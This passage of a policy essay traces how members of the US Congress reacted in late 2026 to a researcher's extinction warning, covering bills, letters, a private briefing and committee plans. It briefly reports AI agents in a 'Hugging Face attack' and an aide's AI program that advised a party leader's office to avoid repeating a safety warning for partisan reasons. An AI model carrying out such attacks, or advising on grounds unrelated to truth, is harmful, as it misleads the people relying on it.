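On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at above 10%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

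Hubinger's estimate is well above what most of the national security professionals thought. About three-quarters of them put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 below 10%, and that is a less extreme outcome with more than twice as long to happen. A member who accepted Hubinger's number would have agreed with a worried minority of informed people, but would still have been closer to the advisers' answers than a member who dismissed the outcome as impossible.

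The senior Democrat who told Solender that Coxon was wrong also said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Crawford and Sobel's model gives some support for discounting extreme predictions, since an adviser with an agenda gains by exaggerating. But this reasoning applies poorly to Coxon, who gave up money to speak. That is fair evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. Part of his claim was about what AI developers believe, and several of them immediately confirmed that part.

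Dozens of members called for action that week, mostly Democrats. The most revealing cases are members whose earlier positions are on record.

Ted Cruz chairs the Senate committee that tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. By 10 September he was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republican leader, John Thune. Sources told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Despite the apparent reversal, someone who dislikes a patchwork of state laws could consistently support a single national one.

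In 2023 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a plan for licensing AI. In September 2026 Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and called the company's test "reckless". He has wanted tighter control of AI companies for three years, even when his party's leaders wanted less. Holding that position against his party's leaders is better evidence of belief than taking it in the week of Coxon's resignation, though Hawley also benefits from his reputation as a critic of big technology companies.

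Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in sponsoring a bill to require AI developers to include a way for people to shut their systems down. He later reacted to Coxon by writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for careful policymaking, which on its own could make him look like a sceptic.

Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, said on 13 September that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). That month, an AI program that one of his aides had built advised hearings "rather than a bill", according to Mesa's *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (2026). It also suggested that Jeffries avoid repeating the researcher's concerns because the researcher's company had donated to Democrats. Jeffries' office said that he hadn't known about the program and had never used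 its material. Still, the advice is a rare written example of how a party leader's office might choose a position on AI for reasons unrelated to whether the warning is true.

#### A private briefing

Sanders invited senators of both parties to an hour-long private briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists three speakers, none from an AI company: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

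Meeting in private probably made senators more open to facts. But Hinton and Tegmark had been warning about AI for years, so senators who knew this had little to learn from another warning. Cotra was probably the most useful speaker, because she could describe what the agents had done and senators could check her account against other investigations. Tegmark's testimony and that month's national security survey were not fully independent evidence, because the Future of Life Institute was involved in both. Nobody appears to have asked the senators to estimate the danger before and after the hour-long meeting.

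#### A Democratic letter

The day after the briefing, Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation* that 107 House Democrats had asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. That was more than five times as many as had signed the August letter, and about half of all House Democrats.

The growth is evidence of a change in position. But a letter that blames a Republican Speaker for going on holiday seven weeks before an election also appeals to Democrats who have no view on AI, and it gave Republicans who shared the worry a reason not to sign. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, had called for a special session on AI a week earlier.

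By then, party leaders were giving their members different cues. President Trump said on 10 September that he did not share the concern that AI could cause human extinction. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that Republicans should be ashamed of doing nothing for four years. His colleague Greg Landsman called regulating AI "so straightforward" because, he said, everyone wanted it, including the industry. OpenAI had just emailed congressional offices asking for safety legislation, but a campaign fund backed by its president was still spending heavily in favour of light rules.

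AI had not yet split the parties as thoroughly as climate change did after 2009. Republicans disagreed about new rules, and several of the most active supported them. But the policy tools under discussion could still divide the parties. In the 2021 survey, Republican state legislators favoured looser oversight even when they shared Democrats' worries, and the proposals of late 2026 involved regulators with the power to refuse approval.

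### After the election

The House recessed for six weeks, and on 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. Four kinds of evidence show how much of lawmakers' concern in September lasted.

Bills are the strongest sign of what lawmakers believe about AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals on the most advanced AI that members of Congress had published by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test AI models and block dangerous ones. None of them has become law.

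| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how quickly AI abilities grow |

Drafting a bill takes months of staff time, so these proposals are better evidence of lasting interest than a letter. Their requirement for approval before release is close to the licences that Hawley and Blumenthal suggested in 2023. For two years hardly anyone in power wanted that idea, but lawmakers could take it up again when attention returned.

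All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte had wanted a national law that overrode state ones, and Trahan had agreed to that in the spring. Between June and December her party won the right to set the agenda, which explains the change at least as well as a new belief about AI would.

The second sign is members' plans for a committee. Lieu and Foster spent September pressing for a House select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan one. Solender found wide support, but also some members who privately resented losing jurisdiction to a new panel. Jeffries was reportedly open to the idea but had not decided. In November the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, was still arguing for a committee drawn from both chambers, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee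 on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026). On this evidence, a select committee in 2027 is a serious possibility but not yet a settled plan.

Voters are a third reason to expect the concern to last. Foster told Politico that AI was consistently among the top issues that people at home raised with him, and sometimes the top one. British MPs in 2016 did not get this prompting on climate change. A member who drops AI in 2027 may hear complaints. But laws that do nothing about superintelligence may satisfy voters who are angry about data centres or layoffs.

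Members' attention in late November suggests the opposite. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects members' statements about the technology investigations they plan for 2027. The entries for 22 and 23 November concern Nvidia, which makes most advanced AI chips. Its board had just reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Congress was looking into whether the company had obeyed limits on chip exports. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation", and several Republicans also demanded answers.

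Two days of entries are too few to show that members had forgotten Coxon, and the tracker has a separate category for AI companies. But long-range risks usually lose lawmakers' attention this way. A scandal with named people, a foreign rival and possible lawbreaking gives a committee much more to do next month than a 10% chance of disaster in the 2030s. Rick Crawford and Pete Ricketts, two of the Republicans who reacted to the Nvidia news, were on the January list as members worried mainly about China, so they didn't need to change their minds about AI in September to be busy with it in November.

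How much of this lasts will also depend on turnover in Congress. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat on the January list, had said he was writing an "AGI Safety Act" to require human-level AI to follow human values and laws. In 2026 he gave up his House seat to run for the Senate, so another member would have to sponsor the bill in the next House.
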